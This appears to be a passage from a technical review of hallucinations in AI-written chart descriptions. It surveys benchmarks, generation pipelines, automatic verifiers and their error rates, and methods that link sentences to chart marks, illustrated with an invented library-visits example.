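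| Normal: answerable | How many people visited in 2021? | 58.6 | 67.8 | 67.4 | 50.6 |
| All questions | | 49.3 | 34.4 | 22.4 | 54.2 |

Most models did worst on questions with a false premise, and six of the open models got none of them right. Among the question types, open-ended questions usually had the lowest scores. GPT-5 scored 20.2% on them and 42.8% on descriptive questions.

The overall scores are a weak measure of how well a model reads charts, because 823 of the 1,062 questions had no proper answer. GPT-5 did better than Qwen2.5-VL-72B on the answerable questions but scored 20 points lower overall. The grading was also strict. On irrelevant questions, a model had to point out the mismatch and not try to answer, so even a correct answer from general knowledge counted as a failure.

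More reasoning had almost no effect, and GPT-5 scored 34.5% at its high setting. General methods for reducing hallucination in image models did little better. The most effective of the three tested uses an object detector to check what is in the picture. It raised a weak model's score from 4.1% to 11.2% but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's from 54.2% to 51.4%.

Telling the model that it could say a question had no answer made a much larger difference. On the unanswerable questions from another benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-3B recognised 1.4% without this instruction and 76.0% with it. For the 7B version, the figures were 18.0% and 56.6%. Wang and colleagues left such instructions out of ChartHal on the grounds that they make models too ready to abstain. A test with only unanswerable questions can't show whether this happens, because abstaining is always correct.

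ChartHal's percentages don't carry over directly to chart descriptions, because people who request a description usually don't pose an explicit question. But asking a model for causes and implications has the same effect as asking an open-ended question about missing information. Newer models still go beyond the chart. In one *Chartography* chart, a curve stopped short of the value in question. Engineers use the curve's lowest plotted value in that case, but many of the models extended the curve, and one made up a formula.

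### Letting programs do the analysis

*ChartInsighter* tries to prevent errors by having the language model do as little of the analysis as possible. It starts from the data table and the chart's specification, and divides the work among three agents, each a copy of GPT-4 with different instructions.

To find patterns, a program cuts each line into segments at its significant highs and lows, merges neighbouring segments that vary little, and calculates each segment's maximum, minimum and volatility. The first agent uses these figures to describe each line. The second compares the lines three times and keeps the version that most attempts agree on. Another program then tests whether the lines cross, ranks them in each period and works out which dates a vague phrase such as "mid-century" refers to.

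The third agent drafts a summary. The second agent looks for missing findings and sends them back to the third, and they repeat this until the second finds nothing new or they reach five rounds. Most charts need two or three rounds.

To check for consistency, GPT-4 picks out sentences that may present a local high as the overall one or exaggerate a change, then analyses the data for those sentences again. If the new result differs, it corrects the sentence. In one case it changed Apple's maximum from 1.48 to 3.38. The system needs this step partly because it works on segments and so keeps finding highs that are only local.

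Wang and colleagues evaluated ChartInsighter on their dataset of 75 line charts, 25 at each of three levels of complexity. Each chart has a reference summary made by people and one summary each from ChartInsighter, GPT-4 and VL2NL, for a total of 2,693 sentences. ChartInsighter had 0.14 hallucinations per sentence, GPT-4 had 0.48 and VL2NL had 1.63. The rate can exceed 1 because a sentence can have several problems. ChartInsighter runs on GPT-4, so in this comparison its method reduced the hallucination rate by about 70%, but it took a median of 87 seconds per chart.

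The number of false statements may not have fallen by as much, because the count also includes omissions, as it did in the earlier test on 20 charts. Omissions were the most common problem in the summaries from both GPT-4 and VL2NL, and the drafting rounds are largely meant to fix them. The evaluation also compares whole systems, so it can't separate the effect of the calculations from that of the voting or the final check.

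Programs are best at handling errors with an exact definition, such as wrong extremes, directions and dates. ChartInsighter has no step aimed at false claims that a pattern repeats or that a line is stable. Words of degree also remain difficult. In the paper's worked example, the system called the fall in British coal emissions after 1955 "sharp", although American emissions on the same chart had fallen far more steeply. The user had to ask for a correction.

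### When there is only an image

Most charts on the web come without their data, so a model has to read the values from the image before a program can calculate anything. Qu and Zhang (2026), in *From Data to Insights*, tried this with small open models. One model converts the chart into a Python dictionary of labels and values. A second model writes a program to compute statistics, an interpreter runs it, and a third model writes the summary from the chart and the results.

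The results were mixed. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the BLEU score fell from 3.4 for a direct request to 3.1 with code on one set of charts, and from 2.5 to 1.7 on another. With the smallest DeepSeek model, it fell from 2.5 to 0.3 on the first set. BLEU measures overlap with reference wording, so these numbers don't show that the summaries became less accurate, but they give no reason to expect a reduction like ChartInsighter's. The interpreter confirms only that the code runs. If the dictionary wrongly gives 112 for the library's 2024 visits, the program will calculate a rise from 2023 without raising an error. Wang and colleagues found the same carry-over of extraction errors in *ChartFI*.

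Another approach is to correct the summary after it is written. *ChartLens* (2026) gives a model the chart image, the summary and the text that character recognition found in the chart, and tells it to make the smallest edits that fix the summary. The recognised text should help with names and printed numbers, but the model still has to judge the height of an unlabelled point from the image.

The problem is smaller when the system describing the chart also draws it. In *EvidFuse* (2026), a system for writing data reports, an agent creates each chart with code as the text is being written and captions it while the data are still available. But a model that has the data can still use them poorly. When Eliza and Rahman added tables, captions or similar material to the image, the share of numbers in "direct" claims that matched the reference data rose by 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and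 6.6 for Llama 4 Scout. The change for Gemini 3.5 Flash was too small to distinguish from zero. Across all conditions, 77.5% of these numbers matched, and some of the others may have been correctly calculated from the data.

### What went wrong in the library description

The chart contradicts two statements in the invented library description. The statements also contradict each other, so no single set of values, correct or misread, could make both true. Misreading the chart therefore can't explain both errors, and at least one arose after the model had read it.

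"They peaked in 2023" probably describes a local high without giving the period. A model describing the recovery could easily leave out "since 2020". Taking the maximum of the whole column would expose the error, and ChartInsighter's final check looks for this kind of sentence.

The false statement "They then rose every year to 2024" has more possible causes. A model that worked from the image could have read the last point too high or continued the slope of the previous three years. A model that had the table could have summarised the recovery and ignored the drop in the final year. A program has to compare each year with the one before to catch the error. ChartInsighter splits a line only at significant highs and lows, so it might treat a 4.5% dip as part of the rise before it.

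Calculation cannot correct a causal claim such as "Longer opening hours drove the recovery". The useful measures are training the model on captions that describe only what the chart shows and using a prompt that lets it write that the chart does not show a cause. If the editor still wants an explanation, the model can label it as speculative.

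## How can a program check a description?

Better generation still leaves some false statements in chart descriptions, so a program that checks the finished text is useful. This program, called a verifier, takes a chart and a text and returns a verdict or a score. Researchers have trained small models to recognise supported sentences, recovered the data table from the picture and reasoned over it, prompted large multimodal models to assess the text, and redrawn the chart from the text to compare the two pictures. A verifier's results are less reliable the more errors it misses, and a published accuracy figure can hide how many it misses.

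### Training a model on true and false sentences

A chart entails a sentence if the sentence follows from what the chart shows. A visual entailment model learns to predict directly from the image whether the chart entails a given sentence. Huang and colleagues trained one called ChartVE, but they first made their own training data because there was no large collection of chart descriptions with each sentence labeled true or false.

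For true examples, they took question-and-answer pairs from two existing datasets and rewrote them as statements. A question about library visits in 2021 with the answer 75,000 would become "The library had 75,000 visits in 2021". They also split captions from two caption collections into sentences. They then made false examples in three ways:

- They replaced a value or label with another from the same column of the underlying table ("The library had 90,000 visits in 2021").
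- They replaced a trend word with its opposite, such as "increase" with "decrease".
- They paired a chart with a caption that belonged to a different chart.

The researchers used about 595,000 pairs of charts and sentences to train UniChart, a small model that already handled chart questions, to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a chart image entails a sentence.

The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each word that it might produce next. ChartVE takes the logits for "yes" and "no" and applies the softmax function, which turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

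s = e^(l_yes) / (e^(l_yes) + e^(l_no))

The score s depends only on the difference between the logits. If they are equal, s is 0.5, and if the "yes" logit is 0.8 higher, s is about 0.69. A caption's score is the lowest score among its sentences. If the five sentences about the library scored 0.93, 0.41, 0.35, 0.88 and 0.22, the caption would score 0.22. Taking the minimum fits the rule that one wrong sentence makes a caption non-factual. But one misjudged sentence can give an accurate caption a low score, and a long caption has more sentences to misjudge.

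Huang and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare the verifier's scores with the human labels in CHOCOLATE. Kendall's tau measures how closely the verifier's ordering of pairs of captions matches people's ordering. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation.

| Verifier | Captions by GPT-4V and Bard | Captions by GPT-4 from an extracted table | Captions by small chart models |
|---|---|---|---|
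| ChartVE | 0.178 | 0.091 | 0.215 |
| GPT-4V | 0.157 | 0.205 | 0.215 |
| Bard | −0.014 | 0.105 | 0.291 |
| GPT-4 with an extracted table | 0.129 | 0.117 | 0.109 |

ChartVE did best on the captions from large multimodal models, but its correlation with the annotators' judgments was still weak, at 0.178. Ignoring ties, ChartVE and the annotators ordered about 59% of pairs the same way. Huang and colleagues point out that small models make obvious mistakes, such as nonsense and made-up content, while large models often make errors about a point's position relative to an axis.

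ChartVE's training data probably contributed too. None of the three alterations produces a magnitude error, such as "plunged" for a small dip. Some of the sentences labeled true were also doubtful. In *Faithful Chart Summarization with ChaTS-Pi*, Krichene, Piccinno and colleagues (2024) had people check 60 reference summaries from Chart-to-Text, one of ChartVE's two sources of captions, and found that the charts did not support 40% of the sentences. A model trained on such captions learns to accept some unsupported statements.

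### Recovering the table and reasoning over it

Krichene and colleagues built a verifier, ChaTS-Critic, that uses a model called DePlot to convert the chart image into a table. PaLM-2, Google's main language model at the time, then reasons step by step to judge whether a sentence is supported, using only this table. It does this eight times for each sentence, and the score is the share of favourable verdicts. The threshold for accepting a sentence is 0.75, or six favourable verdicts out of eight.

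The team also used the critic to improve summaries. Their system, ChaTS-Pi, generates ten candidates for each chart, removes the sentences the critic rejects, and picks the candidate that lost the smallest share of its sentences.

To test the critic, ten volunteers judged every sentence in several sets of summaries for the same 60 charts. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

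| Summaries | Sentences | Unsupported, according to people | Critic's accuracy | Unsupported sentences caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 150 | 60 (40%) | 82.0% | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| One summary per chart from PaLM-2 | 261 | 64 (25%) | 81.2% | 33 of 64 (52%) |
| The critic's choice from ten PaLM-2 summaries | 302 | 32 (11%) | 92.4% | 11 of 32 (34%) |

The critic's accuracy is highest in the set where it missed the largest share of the errors. A program that accepted every sentence in that set would have been 89.4% accurate, because that share of the sentences was supported. The published recall for the set, 99.3%, is the share of supported sentences that the critic accepted (268 of 270). The critic caught 34% of the errors.

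Selection explains much of this fall. The critic had already chosen these summaries as the best of ten, so many of the errors it could detect were in the nine it rejected. A verifier that helps to choose a text therefore gives a poor measure of that text's quality. The share of sentences that the volunteers considered relevant also fell, from 69% in the ordinary PaLM-2 summaries to 57% after selection and removal, because the critic favours simple sentences over ones that combine several statistics.

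When Krichene and colleagues replaced DePlot's tables with the original ones, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, changed by less than one point, so extracting tables from these charts was not the main difficulty. DePlot had trained on similar charts, though, and could make more mistakes on others. Reasoning caused errors even with perfect tables. On a standard set of statements about Wikipedia tables, PaLM-2 gave the wrong verdict 13% of the time.

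C2TFEC, which Huang and colleagues developed alongside ChartVE, corrects the caption as well as checking it. Many errors in an earlier system came from DePlot, so the researchers trained their own chart-to-table model on about 61,000 charts. GPT-4 receives the resulting table and the caption, explains which parts of the caption conflict with the table, and then rewrites those parts. The explanation lets a person see why each change was made. The goal is to fix the errors with as few edits as possible, since a program could remove every error by deleting the whole caption.

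In a human evaluation on 90 charts, captions corrected by C2TFEC had about half the error rate of captions that GPT-4V corrected from the image. One caption about the issues people considered most important listed crime at 44% and rising prices at 40%. GPT-4V reordered the list but kept the wrong numbers, while C2TFEC put health and social security first at 47% and lowered crime to 21%. GPT-4V was better at removing content that was not in the chart. When GPT-4V judged the corrections, it gave its own high scores that other measures did not support.

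Automatic correction makes a misread table more harmful. If the converter misread the library's 2019 value as 100 thousand, as in the earlier example, C2TFEC might change the true 12.5% shortfall to a false 5% gain. It would also leave the false claim about a 2023 peak uncorrected, because the misread table supports it.

### Asking a multimodal model to judge

A large multimodal model can also look at the chart and the text together and list the errors. Wang and colleagues compared four designs for the verifier in ChartFI-Bench. The verifier worked from either the original description or statements extracted from it, and either judged directly from the image or used code. In the code-based designs, a multimodal model extracted the data from the image, and a language model wrote a program to test the text against those data.

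The test set had 16 descriptions from various models, covering 13 chart types. Two of the researchers labelled 938 points to verify in them, or about 59 per description.

| | Whole description | Extracted statements |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges from the image | Best overall: F1 0.91, recall 0.88 | Better than either code-based design, but less precise than judging the whole description |
| Code tests the extracted data | More precise than code on extracted statements | Recall 0.73 |

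Wang and colleagues do not say whether recall refers to true or false statements, but it must mean the share of errors found, because they attribute the low recall of code on extracted statements to errors that the verifier overlooks. GPT-5.4 also could hardly have scored 0.95 for faithfulness if the judge had accepted only 88% of true statements. The judge's recall of 0.88 therefore means that it missed 12 of every 100 errors. Combined with its F1 of 0.91, this implies a precision of about 0.94, so about 94 of every 100 statements it flagged were false.

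The researchers sorted the failures of all four designs into five types. The library examples are invented.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification omission | The verifier passes over an error that is there in the text | It lists other errors but not "They peaked in 2023" |
| Misjudgment by the model | The model misreads the image or reasons badly about it | It takes the 2024 point to be higher than the 2023 point |
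| Extraction loss | Part of the meaning disappears when the verifier extracts a statement | "Significantly increase" becomes "increases" |
| Data extraction error | The table recovered from the image contains a wrong value | The table gives 112 for 2024 when the value is 105 |
| Code logic error | The program runs but applies the wrong test | It confirms a cluster because one point lies in the region |

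Extraction loss occurs because the verifier stores each finding in a fixed format, which for trends records only a direction, such as INCREASE or DECREASE. If a description says that visits "significantly increased" when they rose by 1%, the stored version omits "significantly". The verifier then checks only whether visits increased, which is true, so the statement passes despite the error.

Code logic errors made up 20.3% of all failures, even though they can occur only in the two code-based designs. The program for the cluster should have tested whether many points lay close together. A description's author and reader both know roughly what "cluster" means, but a program needs an exact rule. The language model had written a bad one.

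The best design read the original text in context, but the faithfulness score still counts errors statement by statement, so these results are not a reason to give a whole description a single verdict. In *SciLens*, Wang and Song (2026) argue against asking a model for a single yes or no even on one scientific claim, because a claim can combine numbers, comparisons and qualifiers. Their system splits a claim into central and background parts and ties each central part to evidence, such as an axis, a legend entry or a table cell. It accepts the claim only if the evidence supports every central part. A verifier that splits claims this way still has to keep the adverbs from the original text.

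The comparison in *ChartFI* is small. It covers 938 points but only 16 charts, and one misread legend can affect many points. The code-based designs also had to recover their data from complicated pictures. A program given the real data would avoid extraction errors, although its logic could still be wrong. In 2024, Krichene and colleagues found that converting the chart to a table first worked better than giving a model the image. Their charts were simpler and their multimodal models were older, and either difference could explain why giving the model the image has since worked better.

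### Marking the exact words

To repair a description, an editor needs to know which words are wrong. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked language models to mark the wrong words in a text, name the type of error and give a reason. The texts were weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that models had written from structured data, so the task involved no chart reading. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test annotated the same 1,200 texts.

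The best models agreed with the crowd workers about as well as two human annotators agreed with each other, but that agreement was not very high. The researchers then reviewed a sample of annotations without knowing whether a person or a model had made them. They judged 45% of the crowd workers' annotations to be correct, compared with 49.5% of the models' annotations and 56.4% of those from reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Half of the model annotations came from a different task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles, and the sample gave rare error types as much weight as common ones. The figures therefore allow a rough comparison of models with people, but they don't show how precise the models would be in ordinary use.

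Even the model annotations that the reviewers considered correct overlapped with the human ones by only 24% of their characters, or 51% when the error type did not have to match. A low agreement score can therefore mean that the human annotators missed an error or marked it differently, so a verifier's score against human labels also depends on the quality of those labels.

Some of the models' mistakes would also matter for charts. The models flagged harmless rounding as misleading, mislabeled real errors, and in one case wrongly stated that the data lacked wind speed measurements. Without detailed instructions, the F1 score of Meta's Llama 3.3 fell from 0.20 to 0.11. The models' clearest advantage is cost. Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini and $500 with crowd workers.

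### Redrawing the chart from the text

Lim and colleagues had people check ChartCap's test captions by comparing each chart with one redrawn from its caption. Their Visual Consistency Score leaves the comparison to a program as well:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the caption and writes code that draws a chart. If the code fails, Claude receives the error message and tries again until it runs.
2. An image model converts the original chart and the redrawn one into lists of numbers, and a program calculates how similar the lists are (their cosine similarity).
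3. The final score is the average similarity over all charts in the test.

A companion measure, OCRScore, uses character recognition to compare the words and numbers on the two charts. It combines the share of the redrawn chart's text that appears in the original with the share of the original's text that appears in the redrawn chart.

Both scores agreed with human preferences more often than measures such as BERTScore, which compares a caption with a reference caption. But they also depend on how detailed a caption is, so a caption can score lower without containing anything false. On one set of charts, captions written by people scored 0.917, while those from a small model trained on ChartCap scored 0.944. In an example from this set, the human caption says simply that values increase, so the chart redrawn from it has a simpler trend than the original. Wang and colleagues also object in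 *ChartFI* that descriptions usually summarise a chart without giving every detail needed to redraw it.

The range of scores is also narrow. Training the same small model on document captions cut its BLEU score almost to zero, but its Visual Consistency Score was still 0.778, compared with 0.893 after training on ChartCap. Line charts look similar whatever their data, so a small error such as a wrong value for 2024 may hardly change the score.

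This method can test little of a text like the library description. The description gives no visitor numbers, so Claude would have to invent them to draw the chart. The claim about opening hours would not appear in the chart. An editor also could not tell from a low score which sentence to fix. The method is better suited to comparing models that write long, detailed captions than to checking a single description.

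### Larger tests of claims against charts

Larger benchmarks measure how well current models judge single claims, although most of these claims do not come from machine-written descriptions. For *ClimateViz*, Su, Si and colleagues (2025) collected 2,896 charts from weather and climate organisations. Volunteers wrote true claims about the charts, and two experts checked the claims. GPT-4o then produced false versions by reversing trends, exaggerating changes or swapping one measure for another. It also made details vaguer, for example by replacing "Florida" with "a coastal region", to produce claims that the chart could neither support nor refute. The benchmark contains 49,862 claims, each labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

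Given the image and its caption, Gemini 2.5 labeled 76.2% of claims correctly, GPT-4o 67.8% and o3 59.3%. A human expert who judged 150 claims got 89.3% right. Requiring the models to write out the facts behind their verdict raised o3's score to 84.6% but lowered Gemini's to 73.2%. Adding a table extracted by DePlot raised o3's score from 59.3% to 64.0% but lowered Gemini's from 76.2% to 57.6%, so an extracted table does not reliably help a model that already has the image.

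Some of the labels are debatable. If a chart shows record rainfall in Florida, a reader who knows that Florida is on the coast could reasonably accept a claim about "a coastal region". False claims made by editing true ones can also be recognizable from their wording alone. A model might learn that exaggerated phrases are usually false, without using the chart.

*Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that avoids this. Annotators took real claims from 180 scientific papers and kept the wording, but altered the table or figure so that it no longer supported the claim, for example by swapping two legend labels. The dataset then pairs the same claim with both the original and the altered evidence.

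Fourteen teams competed on this dataset. The best systems got both versions right for 98.1% of claims by comparing the two versions and giving them opposite labels, which isn't possible for someone checking a description against a single chart. The best system that judged each version separately got both right for 73.8% of claims, and 86.5% of its individual verdicts were correct. Tables made up 60% of the evidence, which probably raised the scores. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models for the competition, and nearly all did worse on figures than on tables.

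Getting one verdict in seven wrong is a high error rate, but the test is deliberately hard because the altered evidence often differs from the original by a single cell or label. *ClimateViz* and the competition also contain a larger share of unsupported claims than a program would ordinarily have to check. About half of the claims in the competition and 70% of those in *ClimateViz* lack support, while most statements in a good model's description are true.

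### How many flags are right when errors are rare

Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 statements, of which 50 are false. That 5% rate is close to what *ChartFI* reports for its best model. If the verifier finds 88% of the errors, as the best design in that comparison did, it catches 44 and misses 6.

The false-alarm rate is the share of true statements that the verifier wrongly flags. Calculating it from precision and recall requires the share of errors among the 938 test points. If errors made up 10% to 25% of those points, the false-alarm rate was roughly 0.6% to 2%. At a rate of 1%, the verifier wrongly flags about 10 of the 950 true statements, so 44 of its 54 flags (82%) are correct.

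The table repeats the calculation for other error rates and for a less careful verifier that flags 5% of true statements.

| False statements per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Flags that are right, 1% false alarms | Flags that are right, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 176 | 24 | 96% | 81% |
| 50 | 44 | 6 | 82% | 48% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 47% | 15% |

The verifier is equally good in every row, but its flags become less reliable as false statements become rarer, because there are more true statements to flag by mistake. When only 10 statements in 1,000 are false, more than half of the statements flagged by even the careful verifier are true, so an editor who deleted every flagged statement would remove more true statements than false ones.

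Checking can still help a great deal. If 50 of every 1,000 statements are false and errors are independent, a description with 20 statements has a 64% chance of containing at least one error. If an editor corrects every false statement that the careful verifier flags, the chance falls to about 11%.

ChaTS-Critic made a different mix of errors on the summaries it had selected itself. It flagged 13 of 302 sentences and was right about 11 of them, but it missed 21 other unsupported sentences. Checking only the flagged sentences would have made it look more reliable than it was.

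### Why missed errors inflate faithfulness scores

Every error that the judge misses counts as a correct statement in the faithfulness score. ChaTS-Critic accepted 80% of the sentences in the ordinary PaLM-2 summaries, while people accepted 75%. In the summaries that ChaTS-Critic had selected, it accepted 96% of the sentences and people accepted 89%.

False alarms push the score the other way. If *e* is the true error rate, *r* the share of errors that the judge finds and *a* its false-alarm rate, the measured error rate is

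m = e × r + (1 − e) × a.

Solving for the true rate gives e = (m − a) / (r − a). A measured rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of 5.7% if the judge finds 88% of errors and raises no false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the true rate is 4.6%. A score of 0.95 may therefore be about right, provided that the judge finds 88% of this model's errors.

That figure comes from descriptions by a mixture of strong and weak models, and the errors of strong models may be harder to find. If the judge found only half of the best model's errors and raised no false alarms, a measured error rate of 5% would mean a true rate of 10%, and the gap between strong and weak models would look larger than it is.

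People can't discover this by reviewing the flags, which reveal false alarms but not missed errors. They have to check a large sample of the accepted statements, because few of them are false. In the example with 50 false statements per 1,000, the verifier accepts about 946 statements, of which only 6 are false.

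## How is a sentence linked to the marks it describes?

To check a sentence, readers have to find the part of the chart it describes. Text and chart are often in different places on a page, so readers must remember the sentence while they search for the right bar or point. Psychologists call this extra effort the split-attention effect. With linked highlighting, readers don't have to search, because the interface highlights the marks a sentence refers to when they point at it.

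### From phrase to highlight

A program needs four steps to do this:

1. Find the words that refer to data.
2. Resolve those words to rows of the data table or to a time range.
3. Find the marks that stand for those rows.
4. Highlight the marks when the reader points at the text.

The table follows a true and a false sentence from the library description through these steps.

| Step | "They ended 12.5% below their 2019 level" (true) | "They then rose every year to 2024" (false) |
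|---|---|---|
| Find the words | "ended", "their 2019 level" | "then", "every year to 2024" |
| Resolve to data | Rows for 2019 (120) and 2024 (105) | Rows from 2020 to 2024 (60, 75, 90, 110, 105) |
| Find the marks | The first and last points | Five points and the four line segments between them |
| Highlight | Two points stand out | Everything from 2020 onwards stands out |
| What the reader sees | The last point is a little lower than the first | The last segment slopes down |

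The second step takes the most interpretation. "Ended" gives no date, so the program has to match it to 2024, the last year in the series, and match "then" to the low of 2020.

The third step is simple arithmetic if a program drew the chart and kept its specification. Suppose the plot is 500 pixels wide and 240 pixels high, and its vertical axis runs from 0 to 120 thousand. Each year then takes up 100 pixels horizontally, and each thousand visits takes up 2 pixels vertically. The 2019 point is at the left edge, 240 pixels up, and the 2024 point is at the right edge, 210 pixels up. A reader can see the 30-pixel gap but can hardly judge by eye whether it amounts to 12.5%, so it helps if the interface also prints the two values. If there is only an image, a program first has to detect the marks, which is much less reliable.

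For the last step, designers mostly fade everything except the relevant marks. *The Evolving Duet of Two Modalities* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 papers on combining text with charts. It lists 42 that link text to marks by fading, colour or animation, and one that draws a line from the words to the mark.

### Crowd workers, templates and suggestions

Early methods relied on people to make the links. In 2014, Kong and colleagues had crowd workers match phrases in a text with bars in the chart beside it, then clustered and merged the answers. The resulting links agreed with reference links at an F1 of about 0.78. The method works with any wording, but crowd workers have to do the matching again for every new article.

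Voder, a system from 2019, avoids the matching problem by writing the sentences itself. It calculates simple facts about the data, such as a maximum, and puts them into template sentences. Because the program computes each fact from specific values, it can store the link to those values with the sentence. When the reader hovers over the text, Voder highlights the corresponding part of the chart. This approach does not help with text from another source.

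Kori (2021) suggests links between text and chart marks to authors who write their own text, and the author accepts or rejects each one. According to Lan and colleagues, Kori can match a phrase to a single point or to an interval, and it can group references. In the library description, "their 2019 level" would need a link to a point, and "rose every year to 2024" would need a link to an interval. The author's review catches many bad links before publication, but someone has to check every suggestion.

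In their 2024 survey, Hoque and Islam found that existing methods for fully automatic linking usually relied on rules of thumb and often produced wrong links. They suggested that models trained on both images and text might do better.

### Links in ChartInsighter

ChartInsighter, which reduced errors by using programs for the analysis, also links sentences to the chart. Its interface puts a dashed line under each sentence that refers to data, and hovering over the sentence highlights the corresponding part of the chart. Wang and colleagues do not explain how the interface chooses that part, but the system already matches time phrases to the data when it generates the summary.

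Sentences are hard to link to marks because text is usually coarser than data. A sentence may refer to "2000–2024" when the table has a value for every day. ChartInsighter can narrow down the values because it has the start and end of each segment that its sentences describe.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the links with an invented journalist who hovers over sentences to check a summary of coal emissions. They did not test whether real readers find more errors this way. The links run only from text to chart. The team suggests adding links from chart to text, which could expose omissions. If a reader points at the library's 2024 dip and no sentence is highlighted, the summary has probably left it out.

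### Pairing sentences with bars in published articles

Chowdhury (2026), in *Connecting Text and Charts Using Large Vision-Language Models*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, built a browser extension that adds links to articles by the Pew Research Center. These articles usually show charts as images without their data, so the system has to recover everything from the page:

1. A multimodal model converts each chart image into a table.
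2. The system compares each paragraph with the charts' titles, captions and tables and picks the best match.
3. The model pairs each sentence with rows of the table. Its instructions tell it to look for names and dates, then for comparisons such as "larger than", and to do simple arithmetic where a sentence gives a difference or a ratio.
4. Image-processing programs locate the bars, pie slices or line points, and the model selects the ones that match the sentence.
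5. The extension highlights those marks and keeps the chart in a sidebar while the reader scrolls.

Chowdhury used two datasets to test how well models pair sentences with table rows. The results below are for one of them, the crowdsourced collection by Kong and colleagues. In the "verified table" columns, the models received a correct table, and in the "image" columns, they had to extract it from the image first. The last column is recalculated from the published percentages.

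| Model | Exact matches, verified table | F1, verified table | Exact matches, image | F1, image | F1, image, all errors counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 0.89 | 40.5% | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 57.8% | 0.79 | 39.5% | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.3% | 0.70 | 28.6% | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 29.1% | 0.55 | 22.2% | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.8% | 0.03 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

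The published F1 scores look much better than the exact matches because they leave out the worst errors. Chowdhury sorts incorrect pairings into those that only miss rows, those that only add rows, and those that do both. The formula is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the share of exact matches, FP the share with only extra rows and FN the share with only missing rows. Pairings with both faults don't appear in it, although they made up 36.9% of Gemini's results from images. If each of these counts once as a false positive and once as a false negative, Gemini's score falls from 0.78 to 0.46. That is a harsh measure, because a sentence with four of its five rows right still counts as a failure. But the published 0.78 doesn't show that Gemini equals the crowd workers, whose score of about 0.78 Kong and colleagues calculated differently.

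The other dataset has 350 Pew charts and 541 paired sentences. Working from the chart images, Gemini found exactly the right rows for 60% of sentences about bar charts, 54% of those about line charts and 58% of those about pie charts. Claude did better on pie charts, at 69%. All the sentences were true because Chowdhury corrected any that contradicted the chart. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the system links false statements, which are the ones a reader most needs to check.

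False statements may well be harder to link, because their parts can match different rows of the data. In "Visits fell to 75,000 in 2020", the year matches the 2020 row but the number matches the 2021 row. A system that gives more weight to the number will highlight the 2021 point, and the false number will look correct.

Once the system has the right rows, it still has to find the marks that show them. On Kong and colleagues' bar charts, Chowdhury's method detected 448 of 772 bars (58%), compared with 193 (25%) for ChartOCR, an existing tool. The results varied widely with chart layout. Chowdhury's method found 43% of vertical bars and 63% of horizontal ones, while ChartOCR found 90% and 3%. If errors in pairing sentences with rows are independent of errors in detecting bars, a sentence about a single bar would get the right highlight about a quarter of the time (40.5% × 58%). Chowdhury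 did not test the extension with readers and lists such a study as future work.

### Finding the evidence for an answer

Other researchers call the task visual attribution. They start with an answer to a question about a chart and look for the marks that support it. An answer is also a statement, so the same methods could link the sentences of a description to the marks they describe.

*ChartCitor* (Goswami, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) divides the task of linking an answer to a chart's marks among six agents. The first extracts a table from the chart, redraws the chart from the table and corrects any differences. The second splits the answer into separate claims. The third writes a short explanation of each row, column and cell, because a bare number such as 105 is hard to match in a search. The fourth discards rows and columns that seem irrelevant, and the fifth ranks the remaining cells.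 The sixth finds the corresponding marks in the image and draws boxes around them.

ChartCitor scored 27.4 out of 100 on intersection over union, which divides the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes by the total area they cover. The best alternative scored 18.6, and asking GPT-4V directly for box coordinates scored 12.5. In a separate evaluation, five people judged the citations for 250 question-and-answer pairs. They rated 41% of ChartCitor's citations completely accurate and another 17% somewhat accurate, compared with 28% and 15% for GPT-4o. Goswami and colleagues clearly improved on direct prompting, but many of the boxes would still point a reader to the wrong part of the chart.

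Suri and colleagues reversed the order in *ChartLens* (2025), whose system finds the marks before checking the answer. This is not the summary corrector of the same name discussed earlier. The system outlines bars and pie slices with image processing and a general segmentation model, and cuts each line into short segments of equal width. It then prints a label on every mark. GPT-4o receives the labelled image, checks whether the answer agrees with the chart, and lists the labels of the marks that support it. The labels let the model identify marks without estimating their coordinates.

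The test set, ChartVA-Eval, contains 1,244 questions with answers from three sources. For bar and pie charts, the score is the F1 for finding the right marks. For line charts, it is the share of correct points that fall inside the highlighted area. The number in brackets is the share of the image that this area covers.

| Source of the charts | Bar charts, F1 | Pie charts, F1 | Line charts, points covered (area) |
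|---|---|---|---|
| Airline filings, drawn for the test | 69.3 | – | 59.1% (1.3%) |
| PlotQA, synthetic charts | 34.7 | – | 51.8% (10.0%) |
| ChartQA, real charts | 64.1 | 48.6 | 77.8% (5.3%) |

When GPT-4o had to give coordinates without labels, its F1 on bar charts was 22.8, 3.3 and 7.8 on the three sources, so labels help a lot. The PlotQA score is probably low because there are more marks to find. Its answers depend on 2.4 marks on average and as many as 12, while each airline question depends on only one.

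The area figures matter because a system can cover every correct point by highlighting the whole chart. LISA, a general image-segmentation model in the same comparison, covered 94.6% of the correct points in the airline line charts, but its highlights took up 63% of the image, so they would rarely help readers find the marks a sentence describes.

### Writing the link before the number

All these methods look for the source of text that already exists, except Voder, which is limited to templates. SymGen makes a language model record the source as it writes. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, give the model a table and tell it to write a placeholder wherever it would otherwise copy a value. For the library, it might write

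> Visits fell from `visits_2019` thousand to `visits_2020` thousand.

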